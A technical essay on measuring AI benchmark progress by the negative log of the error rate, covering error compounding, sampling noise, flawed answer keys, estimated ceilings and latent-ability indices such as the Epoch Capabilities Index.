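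These results mostly concern the middle of the scale. The largest models appear to have passed 90% on only one of the twelve benchmarks, judging by the ratio of absolute to relative prediction errors. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a separate exponent α to each benchmark, whereas the token argument, taken literally, implies that all benchmarks have the same α and differ only in answer length. They offer no mechanism for the formula and leave open whether it comes from a mixture of easy and hard items.

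Other formulas also fit the data. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to a logit corrected for guessing, and the result resembles an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy. A good fit in the middle range is therefore weak evidence for any one scale.

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski et al. rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, this multiplies every error rate by 4/3, which lowers y by 0.12 at every level of accuracy. The correction changes the shape of a trend in z or in the logit but not in y, which is a practical advantage of y.

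### Are step errors constant and independent?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but treating them as independent was a fairly good approximation on the arithmetic they tested. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as it would if errors were independent.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption on longer tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most models almost always got the first turn right. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

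Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the experimenters rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, so errors were correlated. Larger models handled long records better but were still affected by earlier mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were not affected by them, so this correlation depends on how a model is trained.

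Reasoning does not make the error rate per step constant, however. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked two reasoning models to carry out chains of simple arithmetic. The shorter chains were identical to the first half of the longer ones. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt had the largest estimated effect in both models.

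Zhao also found that errors accumulated faster in the second half of a long chain. If the error rate per step were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B fell short of that by about 50 percentage points on average. Zhao tested two fairly small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practical work.

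The logarithmic relation can still hold if the chance of an error changes during a task. A common generalisation, the Weibull curve, sets the chance of completing a task of length n to exp(−(n/s)^k), where s is a length that grows as the system improves. The failure rate stays constant during the task if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. On a short task of fixed length, the error rate is roughly proportional to s^(−k), so cutting it tenfold (one nine) multiplies the feasible length by 10^(1/k). That is a factor of 10 for k = 1, about 46 for k = 0.6 and about 3 for k = 2. The logarithm of the feasible length therefore still rises linearly with y, as long as k is the same across systems.

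The value of k for practical tasks is disputed. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. The estimate for people is 0.37.

Zhao proves that such a curve cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others, the average success rate declines more slowly with task length than any single exponential curve, and a Weibull fit gives a k below 1. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

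Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, the estimates of k were above 1 for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five that could be analysed in the newer one. But the interpretation requires the opening steps of a long task to be as easy as the same steps in a short one, and this condition did not hold in Zhao's own experiments.

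The data are weakest at the high success rates that matter most for the negative log of the error rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, and that it has too few tasks to estimate the 95% horizon confidently. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. According to Ord, the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit similarly well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's.

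### Recovery from mistakes

The step argument also assumes that the system never corrects its mistakes. If it corrects a share r of them, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r), which adds −log10(1 − r) to the step's negative log score. Correcting 90% of mistakes therefore raises that score by 1, whatever the original error rate.

A constant repair rate therefore shifts the line without changing its slope. But repair rates have probably not been constant, because METR's researchers found newer models markedly better at adapting to mistakes than an early version of GPT-4. If the repair rate rises while the rate of initial mistakes falls, y rises faster than the basic argument predicts.

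Outside checks can have a similar effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate returned to about its level in short chains. This requires knowing the correct intermediate value. Majumdar proves a related result for text generation: an ideal verifier limits the accumulation of errors by periodically checking and correcting the output. The feasible length depends on how often someone checks the work as well as on the reliability of each step.

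### Irreducible loss

The token argument uses exp(−L) as the probability of a correct token, which requires the irreducible loss to be negligible. The irreducible loss of ordinary text is not negligible, because many continuations are reasonable. This matters less if a benchmark accepts any correct answer. For example, two programs with different variable names can both pass the same tests, so uncertainty about the names adds to the loss without causing an error.

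Majumdar describes more precisely when errors can fall to zero. The paper defines a reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve. The ceiling is 100% for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs. Questions that lack some relevant fact have a lower ceiling, but supplying the fact can raise it to 100%. When the right output depends on taste, no additional information can raise the ceiling that far.

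The ceiling measures information rather than accuracy, so we cannot derive a maximum benchmark score from it. But any unavoidable errors would limit y. If a benchmark has an unavoidable error rate of 1%, y cannot exceed 2, however much a system improves. A system that makes another 1% of avoidable errors has a y of 1.70. Cutting the avoidable errors tenfold, which would take about 3 million times the compute by the earlier estimate, lowers the total error rate from 2% to 1.1% and raises y only to 1.96.

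### Items of unequal difficulty

Both derivations also treat all items alike. If instead 90% of a benchmark's answers have 10 tokens and 10% have 1,000, y rises from 0.17 to 0.73, 1.14, 1.98 and 2.96 as the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The gain in y per tenfold cut in the loss drops from 0.56 to 0.41, then rises to 0.84 and 0.98.

Progress appears to slow in the middle for the same reason as with the earlier benchmark that mixed easy and hard questions. It then appears to speed up, although the loss falls by the same factor each time. The slope predicted by the token argument returns only when the model also gets most of the hardest items right.

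The same issue arises when we describe systems by a latent ability. In the simplest case, a system solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability and fails the rest. The error rate is then the share of items harder than that ability, so the upper tail of the difficulty distribution determines how y changes with ability near saturation.

If difficulty has a logistic distribution, the error rate falls exponentially at high ability, so y rises in a straight line. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so the error rate falls faster and y bends upwards. The next table compares the two distributions with the same standard deviation.

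| Ability, in standard deviations above the mean difficulty | y with a logistic spread | y with a normal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 3.15 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 6.54 |

At two standard deviations the error rates are almost the same, 2.6% with the logistic spread and 2.3% with the normal spread. After that, each further standard deviation of ability adds about 0.8 nines with the logistic spread, but 1.2, 1.6 and then 2.0 with the normal spread. A benchmark with unusually many very hard items would instead make y flatten. Benchmark designers seldom control the spread of difficulty, so there is no general reason to expect a straight line.

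Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how strong the effect of hard items can be. They studied systems that get several attempts at each problem and succeed if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so y for that problem rises in proportion to k. But across a whole benchmark, performance often follows a power law, in which y rises only with the logarithm of k.

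Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so it takes 9 attempts to reach one nine and 99 to reach two. A single problem with p = 0.5 reaches 2.7 nines after 9 attempts. The average improves more slowly because problems with p close to 0 make up nearly all the remaining failures.

The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate can follow a power law only if there is this kind of tail. It finds such a tail in two datasets, one of small Pythia language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and one of repeated attempts to bypass the safety training of several models. One version of Llama 3 was an exception. Every prompt bypassed its safety training within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of difficult prompts, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. These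 experiments vary the number of attempts rather than training compute, but averaging over items of unequal difficulty affects the results in both cases.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

If y does rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the long-run gap between two developers behaves differently in y than in accuracy. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero even though the developers' effective compute grows at different exponential rates, and "mighty" if the gap persists. Their theorems cover metrics that are smooth, non-decreasing functions of compute.

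The gap on any metric with an upper bound eventually closes, though it may widen for years first, so bounded metrics are meek. An unbounded metric whose growth is regular enough is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, so that the ratio of the metric to log log C tends to zero.

An example with two developers shows why. Their compute grows as b^t C₀ and a^t C₀, where t is time in years, C₀ is their common starting compute, and the yearly growth factors a and b satisfy b > a > 1 (here *a* is not accuracy). Taking the logarithm once gives t ln(b) + ln(C₀) and t ln(a) + ln(C₀), whose difference keeps growing but whose ratio approaches ln(b) / ln(a). Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap between the developers approaches the constant ln(ln(b) / ln(a)). The gap shrinks toward zero on a scale that grows more slowly than log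 log C, and widens without limit on one that grows as fast as log C.

By the token argument, y grows in proportion to log C, so it is mighty. With the growth factors assumed in the paper, effective compute grows about 11.4-fold a year for the leader and 3.8-fold for a developer with constant spending. The leader's advantage therefore grows by about 0.07 nines a year, or one nine in 14 years. The ratio of the leader's nines to the other developer's settles at about 1.8, so a chart of the logarithm of y would show a constant gap. Both accuracies approach 100%, so the gap in accuracy closes. Which gap matters depends on what users value, which is outside the scope of the theorems.

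The result for y holds only if the error rate can fall to zero. If a benchmark has an unavoidable error rate of 0.1%, y cannot exceed 3, and the theorem for bounded metrics applies. The leader's advantage in nines then grows for a time and eventually disappears.

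## Measuring small error rates: sampling noise, wrong answer keys and hidden ceilings

The arguments for using the log of the error rate apply to a system's true error rate. A benchmark gives only an estimate of that rate, based on a limited number of questions and an answer key that may contain mistakes. Near saturation, the estimate depends on a handful of answers marked wrong, and mistakes in the key can account for many of them.

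### The standard error of y

Suppose the n questions of a benchmark are independent random draws from a large pool of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats benchmarks this way and suggests printing a standard error in parentheses beneath every score. For a system that gets a share *a* of the questions right, the standard error of the accuracy is

SE(a) = √(a(1 − a) / n)

A small change in accuracy changes y by 0.434 / (1 − a) times as much, so the standard error of y is approximately

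SE(y) ≈ 0.434 √(a / (n(1 − a)))

The table gives both standard errors for a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond.

| Accuracy | Expected number of errors | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 19.8 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, its standard error falls to a fifth of its initial value, while the standard error of y, the negative log of the error rate, rises tenfold. At 99% accuracy, the standard error of y is as large as the change in y from halving the error rate.

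The product n(1 − a) in the formula is the expected number of errors, k, and near the top of the scale the standard error of y is about 0.434 / √k. The precision of y therefore depends on how many errors a system makes, and adding questions helps only because it produces more errors. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 19 expected errors, which means about 190 questions at 90% accuracy, 1,900 at 99% and 19,000 at 99.9%.

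If one system makes ten mistakes on 500 questions and another makes five, the gap in y is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.24 when the two sets of mistakes are independent. Both systems take the same test, so comparing them question by question can be more precise. In the most favourable case, the second system's five mistakes are all among the first's ten. The systems then differ on five questions, and the second answers all five correctly. If two equally good systems differed on five questions, one of them would get all five right one time in sixteen.

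Sampling noise also affects trend lines. Ordinary least squares weights every point equally, but weighting by the precision of y would give a score of 50% on 198 questions 99 times the weight of a score of 99%. The latest points are the least reliable, yet they have the most influence on whether a trend seems to accelerate.

Related questions increase the standard error. If the 198 questions formed 66 groups of three, and a system always got a whole group right or a whole group wrong, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large. Running the same test several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

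### Perfect scores

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when there are very few errors. A system with a true accuracy of 99% makes about two errors on average on 198 questions, but 14% of the time it makes none. Good luck also changes y more than bad luck does. Making one error instead of two raises y by 0.30, making three instead of two lowers it by 0.18, and a perfect score makes y infinite.

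The usual formula for the standard error of accuracy gives exactly zero for a perfect score, as if the measurement were certain. In one simulation with 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which stays usable at 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the result with a prior assumption about the accuracy.

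A perfect score still puts an upper limit on the error rate e. The chance of answering all n questions correctly is (1 − e)^n, which drops below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n. Two models solved all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, which gives an exact limit of 9.5%, so y is at least 1.0 for each with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 198 questions would raise that lower bound to 1.8.

Analysts can't plot an infinite value, so they have to replace it with a finite one. They can cap the accuracy at a chosen maximum, which is called clipping, or add half an error to every error count. They can also use a flat Bayesian prior, which treats all error rates as equally likely before the test. The expected error rate after k errors in n questions is then (k + 1) / (n + 2), as if the system had given one more right answer and one more wrong one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a flat prior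 for its error bars on accuracy.

Suppose the best systems of five successive years make 16, 8, 4, 2 and 0 errors on 198 questions.

| Treatment of the scores | Yearly gains in y |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, infinite |
| Clip accuracy at 99.5% | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 |
| Clip accuracy at 99.9% | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 1.00 |
| Add half an error to every count (and one question to n) | 0.29, 0.28, 0.26, 0.70 |
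| Flat prior | 0.28, 0.26, 0.22, 0.48 |

Progress in the last year looks either steady or more than three times as fast as before, depending on the treatment. The data don't support a break in the trend, because if the error rate kept halving, the last system would make one error on average and score perfectly 37% of the time.

The last two treatments also increasingly shrink the earlier gains, so they create a mild slowdown followed by a jump. After the jump, every treatment produces a plateau because all later perfect scores get the same value, even if the systems keep improving.

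Fitting the trend to the error counts is better, because a count of zero then needs no replacement. If we assume the error rate falls by the same factor each year and choose the factor that makes the five counts most probable, y rises by about 0.34 a year. The standard error is about 0.08, so this estimate is consistent with a steady rise of 0.30 a year.

### Wrong answer keys

A longer test reduces sampling noise but not the error from wrong answer keys. Suppose a system's real mistakes fall from 16% of the questions to 8, 4, 2 and 1% in successive years, and another 3% of the questions have wrong keys, so every system is marked wrong on them.

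| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 16% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| True y | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Measured error rate | 19% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| Measured y | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| y after subtracting 3.9 points | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 1.96 | 3.00 |

True y rises by 0.30 every year, but the yearly gain in measured y falls from 0.24 to 0.10, which is a false slowdown. Measured y can never exceed 1.52, the value for an error rate of 3%.

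Subtracting exactly 3 points from the measured error rate would restore the true trend. Subtracting 3.9 points instead makes the yearly gains falsely appear to rise from 0.33 to 1.04, because the extra 0.9 points are a small share of a real error rate of 16% but nine-tenths of a rate of 1%.

An analyst could easily make a mistake of this size. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen questions from a large benchmark and finds nine wrong keys, the estimated rate of wrong keys is 3%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Checking every question removes this sampling error, but the auditor can still misjudge individual keys.

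### Audits of answer keys

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Their counts of faulty questions are lower bounds, because they did not inspect a question when every model's answer matched the key.

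In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were flawed, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%. In SVAMP, a simpler set of word problems, 30 of 300 were flawed, and in the reading test SQuAD2.0, 90 of 250 were flawed. Three sets of program-generated logic puzzles had few or no flaws.

Cleaning the SVAMP sample cut the average model's errors from 18.8 to 4.3, which raises y from 1.20 to 1.80 with no change in the models. On GSM8K, average errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2, which raises y from 1.47 to 1.72. On Winograd WSC, which tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to, only 10% of the errors came from faults in the benchmark.

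These figures also show why subtracting the share of flawed questions from the error rate is a poor correction. Flaws affected 9% of the GSM8K sample, but the average model lost about 5 marks in 300 to them, or 1.6 percentage points, because models often give the answer in the key even when the question is flawed. Subtracting 9 points from the average error rate of 3.4% would give a negative number.

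Once the answer keys are cleaned, sampling noise is again the main problem. On the 274 remaining GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, OpenAI's o1 (at high reasoning effort) made two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) made three. Their values of y range from 1.96 to 2.44, but none of the differences is statistically meaningful.

More recent audits have found errors in much harder benchmarks. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the flawed problems and removed 12. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, accuracy on the old version could not have exceeded 58%, and y could not have exceeded 0.38. According to systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems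 had found proportionally fewer errors, with two wrong reference answers and six cases of missing assumptions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Each task requires a model to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. An automated pipeline with a final human judgement put the broken share at 27.4%, and software engineers who reviewed the suspect tasks put it at 34.1%. The best pass rate had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks.

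Some of those passes may be undeserved, because one kind of flaw is a test that checks too little and lets incomplete solutions through. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the pipeline in 4.1%. Undeserved passes and undeserved failures affect y differently. If the tests reject a share w of correct solutions and accept a share v of wrong ones, the measured error rate is

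w(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

As e approaches zero, the measured error rate approaches w, so undeserved failures limit y to about −log10(w). If only undeserved passes occur, the measured error rate is (1 − v)e, which raises y by the constant −log10(1 − v) and leaves the trend unchanged. For example, accepting a tenth of all wrong solutions adds about 0.05 to y.

Grading software can mark correct answers wrong even when the answer key is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

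Auditors increasingly use AI models to check answer keys. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 medical questions, chosen mainly because the leading models disagreed on them or all twelve models under study had missed them. It raised 136 objections to the published key, and 125 survived a second reviewer instructed to defend the key. Removing the affected questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 86.83% to 89.87%, which adds 0.11 to y. The same gain in points would raise y far more for a system at 96%.

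When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, or the models may share a misconception. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. A model with access to authoritative sources found the key wrong in 23.8% of them and correct in 65.4%. In the medical audit, by contrast, the objection to the key survived for 59 of 94 questions that no model had solved and on which at least eight models agreed.

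A few disputed answer keys can make a large difference on GPQA Diamond. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones, and found six in GPQA Diamond. The paper treats all of the benchmark's keys as correct, because only specialists can judge them, and attributes the pattern to strong models choosing plausible wrong options.

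In its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra highest, at 96.3%, which gives a y of 1.43. If the six keys were wrong and the model lost six marks because of them, its real error rate would be only 0.7%, and y would be about 2.2. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which concerns tests with images, advises caution about any gap between models that is smaller than the benchmark's defect rate. Near the top of GPQA Diamond, even a handful of defective questions would make the defect rate larger than most gaps between models.

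### Ceilings estimated from the curve

An analyst can estimate a benchmark's ceiling from past scores, without checking the answer key, by fitting an S-shaped curve and finding the level at which it flattens. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses this method to estimate ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. Each curve has four adjustable parameters and is fitted to seven record scores for MMLU and eight for GPQA Diamond.

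The MMLU data barely favour a ceiling. The paper compares curves by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. The logistic curve scored 25.9 and a straight line, which has no ceiling, scored 27.0. This difference is too small to rule out the line. For the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the straight line was the best fit. The evidence for a slowdown was much stronger on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic curve scored 16.7 and the line scored 29.6.

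Later models scored above the estimated ceiling for GPQA Diamond, which was based on scores up to December 2025. By September 2026, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* had 17 models above 92%, with the best at 95.45%. On a test of 198 questions, the gap between the first and seventeenth models is only about 1.3 standard errors. But with so many models above 92%, that figure is very unlikely to be the benchmark's limit.

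These estimates are fragile because small changes in a score can move the fitted ceiling a long way. A logistic curve that starts from zero has three parameters (its ceiling, midpoint and steepness), so three equally spaced scores determine it exactly. Scores of 50, 75 and 90% give a ceiling of 100%. If the last score is 88% instead, the ceiling drops to 95%, and if it is 92%, the ceiling rises to an impossible 106%. Two percentage points is about one standard error for a score of 90% on 198 questions, so ordinary sampling error in one score determines whether y appears to have a limit of 1.3 or no limit.

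The estimated ceiling also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve is symmetric, so its early rise determines how it levels off, and any later slowdown in progress lowers the estimated ceiling. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether systems stopped improving or ran out of questions they could get right.

Correcting y with a fitted ceiling creates another problem. If we subtract 8 points of supposedly unavoidable errors from GPT-6 Astra's 3.7% on GPQA Diamond, the result is negative and has no logarithm. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which suits their saturation index. On a log scale, this choice would always put the current best system at infinity.

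### Estimating failure rates below 0.1%

Researchers can largely avoid wrong answer keys and short tests by generating the questions. Kim and colleagues did this with nine templates based on GSM8K, using a formula to compute the answer to every version. The remaining obstacle is the number of runs required. A researcher who samples questions at random needs about 10 million runs, which yield about 100 failures, to estimate a failure rate of 0.001% (five nines of reliability) with a standard error a tenth as large.

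Kim and colleagues' method depends on failures clustering on a few inputs. The fraction 2/7 caused most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template. On a question about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a ratio with a single cup of water, and the model kept applying an irrelevant conversion between cups and teaspoons. On a question about harvesting fruit, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a field of 35 units, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

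Majority voting strengthened the clustering because it filtered out occasional errors, leaving mostly the failures that a model repeats every time.

To exploit this pattern, the researchers first sampled questions evenly and noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures. They then made those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, the sampling concentrated on inputs that tend to cause failures. They kept 10 to 50% of the sampling even so that no input was left out.

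Such a sample contains far more failures than even sampling would produce, so each one counts for less. If the method draws a question 20 times as often as even sampling would, a failure on it counts as one-twentieth of a failure. This weighting technique, called importance sampling, makes the average over many samples equal the failure rate under even sampling. Across 100 repeated samples, the 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value about as often as they should.

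For most combinations of model and template, the relative standard error of the error rate was around 1%. Multiplying this by 0.434 gives y a standard error of about 0.004.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit question with 16 votes. With a larger share of even sampling, the factor dropped to about 85. No other combination of model and template exceeded 18, and many were between 1 and 5. The saving almost disappeared for the same Gemini model on a question about popcorn, where it failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out. These factors count all the votes on a question as one run.

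The next table gives y for five of the nine templates, calculated from the estimated failure rates with 16 votes. Where a model never failed, the entry is a lower limit on y, calculated from the paper's upper bound on the failure rate.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with remoras attached | 3.21 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Rolling dice | 1.14 | 1.59 | 2.47 |
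| Popcorn | 1.35 | 2.43 | 1.59 |
| Harvesting fruit | 2.51 | over 5.28 | 3.02 |
| Objects on trays | over 5.28 | 2.79 | over 5.28 |

On the remora question, the 2.4-fold gap in failure rate between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b is much wider than the confidence intervals. An ordinary test could not detect this gap, because if both models answered 198 versions of the question, both would get a perfect score 84% of the time. Differences in log error on a saturated test can be real and measurable, given enough well-chosen runs and a reliable answer key.

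However, the models rank differently on different templates, so a count of nines on one narrow kind of question is a poor guide to the count on another. Averaged over all nine templates, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite have almost the same failure rate, 0.35% and 0.34%, but one leads by more than 0.8 nines on the dice questions and the other by more than 0.8 nines on the popcorn questions. Those two templates account for 89% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average failure rate.

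The value of y also depends on how the model is run. On the remora question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a y of 2.82 with 4 votes, 3.05 with 8 and 3.21 with 16. This increase is as large as the gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b when both use 16 votes.

Kim and colleagues saved money by drawing votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question instead of running the models again. The estimates, especially the limits for models that never failed, rely on these pools representing everything a model might answer.

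The study covers three small models and templated school mathematics, so it does not show whether the failures of larger models on varied work cluster in the same way. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) provides one anecdote suggesting that they do. It reports that the much larger GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly misses one particular GSM8K question, although this is something of a trick question that people get wrong too. Most benchmarks also have no formula for generating 100,000 versions of a question with correct answers. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without majority voting or when a model's failures have no clear pattern.

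### Trends built from record scores

Many charts of AI progress, including the curves used to fit the ceilings, show only record scores. A record is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate the system's true accuracy. On the negative log scale, this bias grows as scores rise because the noise in y grows.

Suppose ten equally good systems take a 198-question test and their errors are independent. The table compares their true y with the expected y of the best result.

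| True accuracy | True y | Expected y of the best of ten | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 1.30 | 1.58 | 0.28 |

When ten systems all have a true accuracy of 95%, the best of them typically makes five or six errors instead of the expected ten. This looks almost like a halving of the error rate, even though the systems are equally good. At 99%, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score. The negative log of a zero error rate is infinite, so the expected best score on that scale is infinite too.

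The growing bias can look like acceleration. When true accuracy rises from 80 to 90% and then from 90 to 95%, the error rate halves each time, and each halving raises true y by 0.30. The expected record, however, rises by 0.37 and then by 0.41. If the number of systems tested each year also increases, the bias grows even faster, because luck tends to inflate the best of a hundred results more than the best of ten.

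Because real systems take the same test and tend to miss the same hard questions, they share part of the sampling noise. This shared part moves all their scores together and doesn't favour the record holder, so the biases in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. Choosing the best of several prompts or settings before publishing a score increases the bias, since it adds another round of selection.

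A lucky record can also hide progress, because better systems with ordinary luck may not beat it and so do not appear on a chart of records. The chart then shows a jump followed by a flat stretch, even if the underlying improvement is smooth. An analyst can reduce this bias by fitting the trend to all the leading systems of each period, or by retesting each record holder on new questions and plotting only the second score.

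## Rival scales compared on held-out data

Most published trend studies use latent-ability scales, which draw on many benchmarks and so depend less on the few errors that determine the negative log score near saturation. Analysts can compare such scales on held-out data, which are results they set aside when fitting a model and then try to predict. Most such tests have used the logit, which nearly equals the negative log score above 90% accuracy.

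### Ability estimated from many benchmarks

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues. They gave each system m an ability C_m, gave each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumed that

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

To predict a score, we subtract the benchmark's difficulty from the system's ability, multiply the result by the slope, and apply the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Since σ is the inverse of the logit, the logit of the score rises linearly with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 0.15, a system whose ability is 10 units above the difficulty has a logit of 1.5 and scores 82%.

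Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. The fit ignores release dates and training compute, so it can show a steady trend over time without assuming one.

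The table shows a constructed example with an easy benchmark (difficulty 130) and a hard one (difficulty 160), both with a slope of 0.15.

| Ability | Score on easy benchmark | y on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50.0% | 0.30 | 1.1% |
| 140 | 81.8% | 0.74 | 4.7% |
| 150 | 95.3% | 1.32 | 18.2% |
| 160 | 98.9% | 1.96 | 50.0% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 2.61 | 81.8% |

Suppose each benchmark has 200 questions. A rise in ability from 130 to 140 adds 64 correct answers on the easy benchmark and about 7 on the hard one. A rise from 160 to 170 adds fewer than 2 on the easy benchmark and 64 on the hard one. The hard benchmark therefore determines most of the ability estimate once the easy one saturates. The negative log score on the easy benchmark still rises by 0.65 between 160 and 170, but that gain is based on fewer than two additional correct answers.

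Real scores overlap in the same way. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an index of 142 and scored 78% on a mock AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

Switching to a harder benchmark works less well when that benchmark is very new. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems did well on them and most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve.

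### A slope for each benchmark

The slope reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, systems go from failing most to passing most over a short range of ability, and the slope is steep.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A system therefore needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

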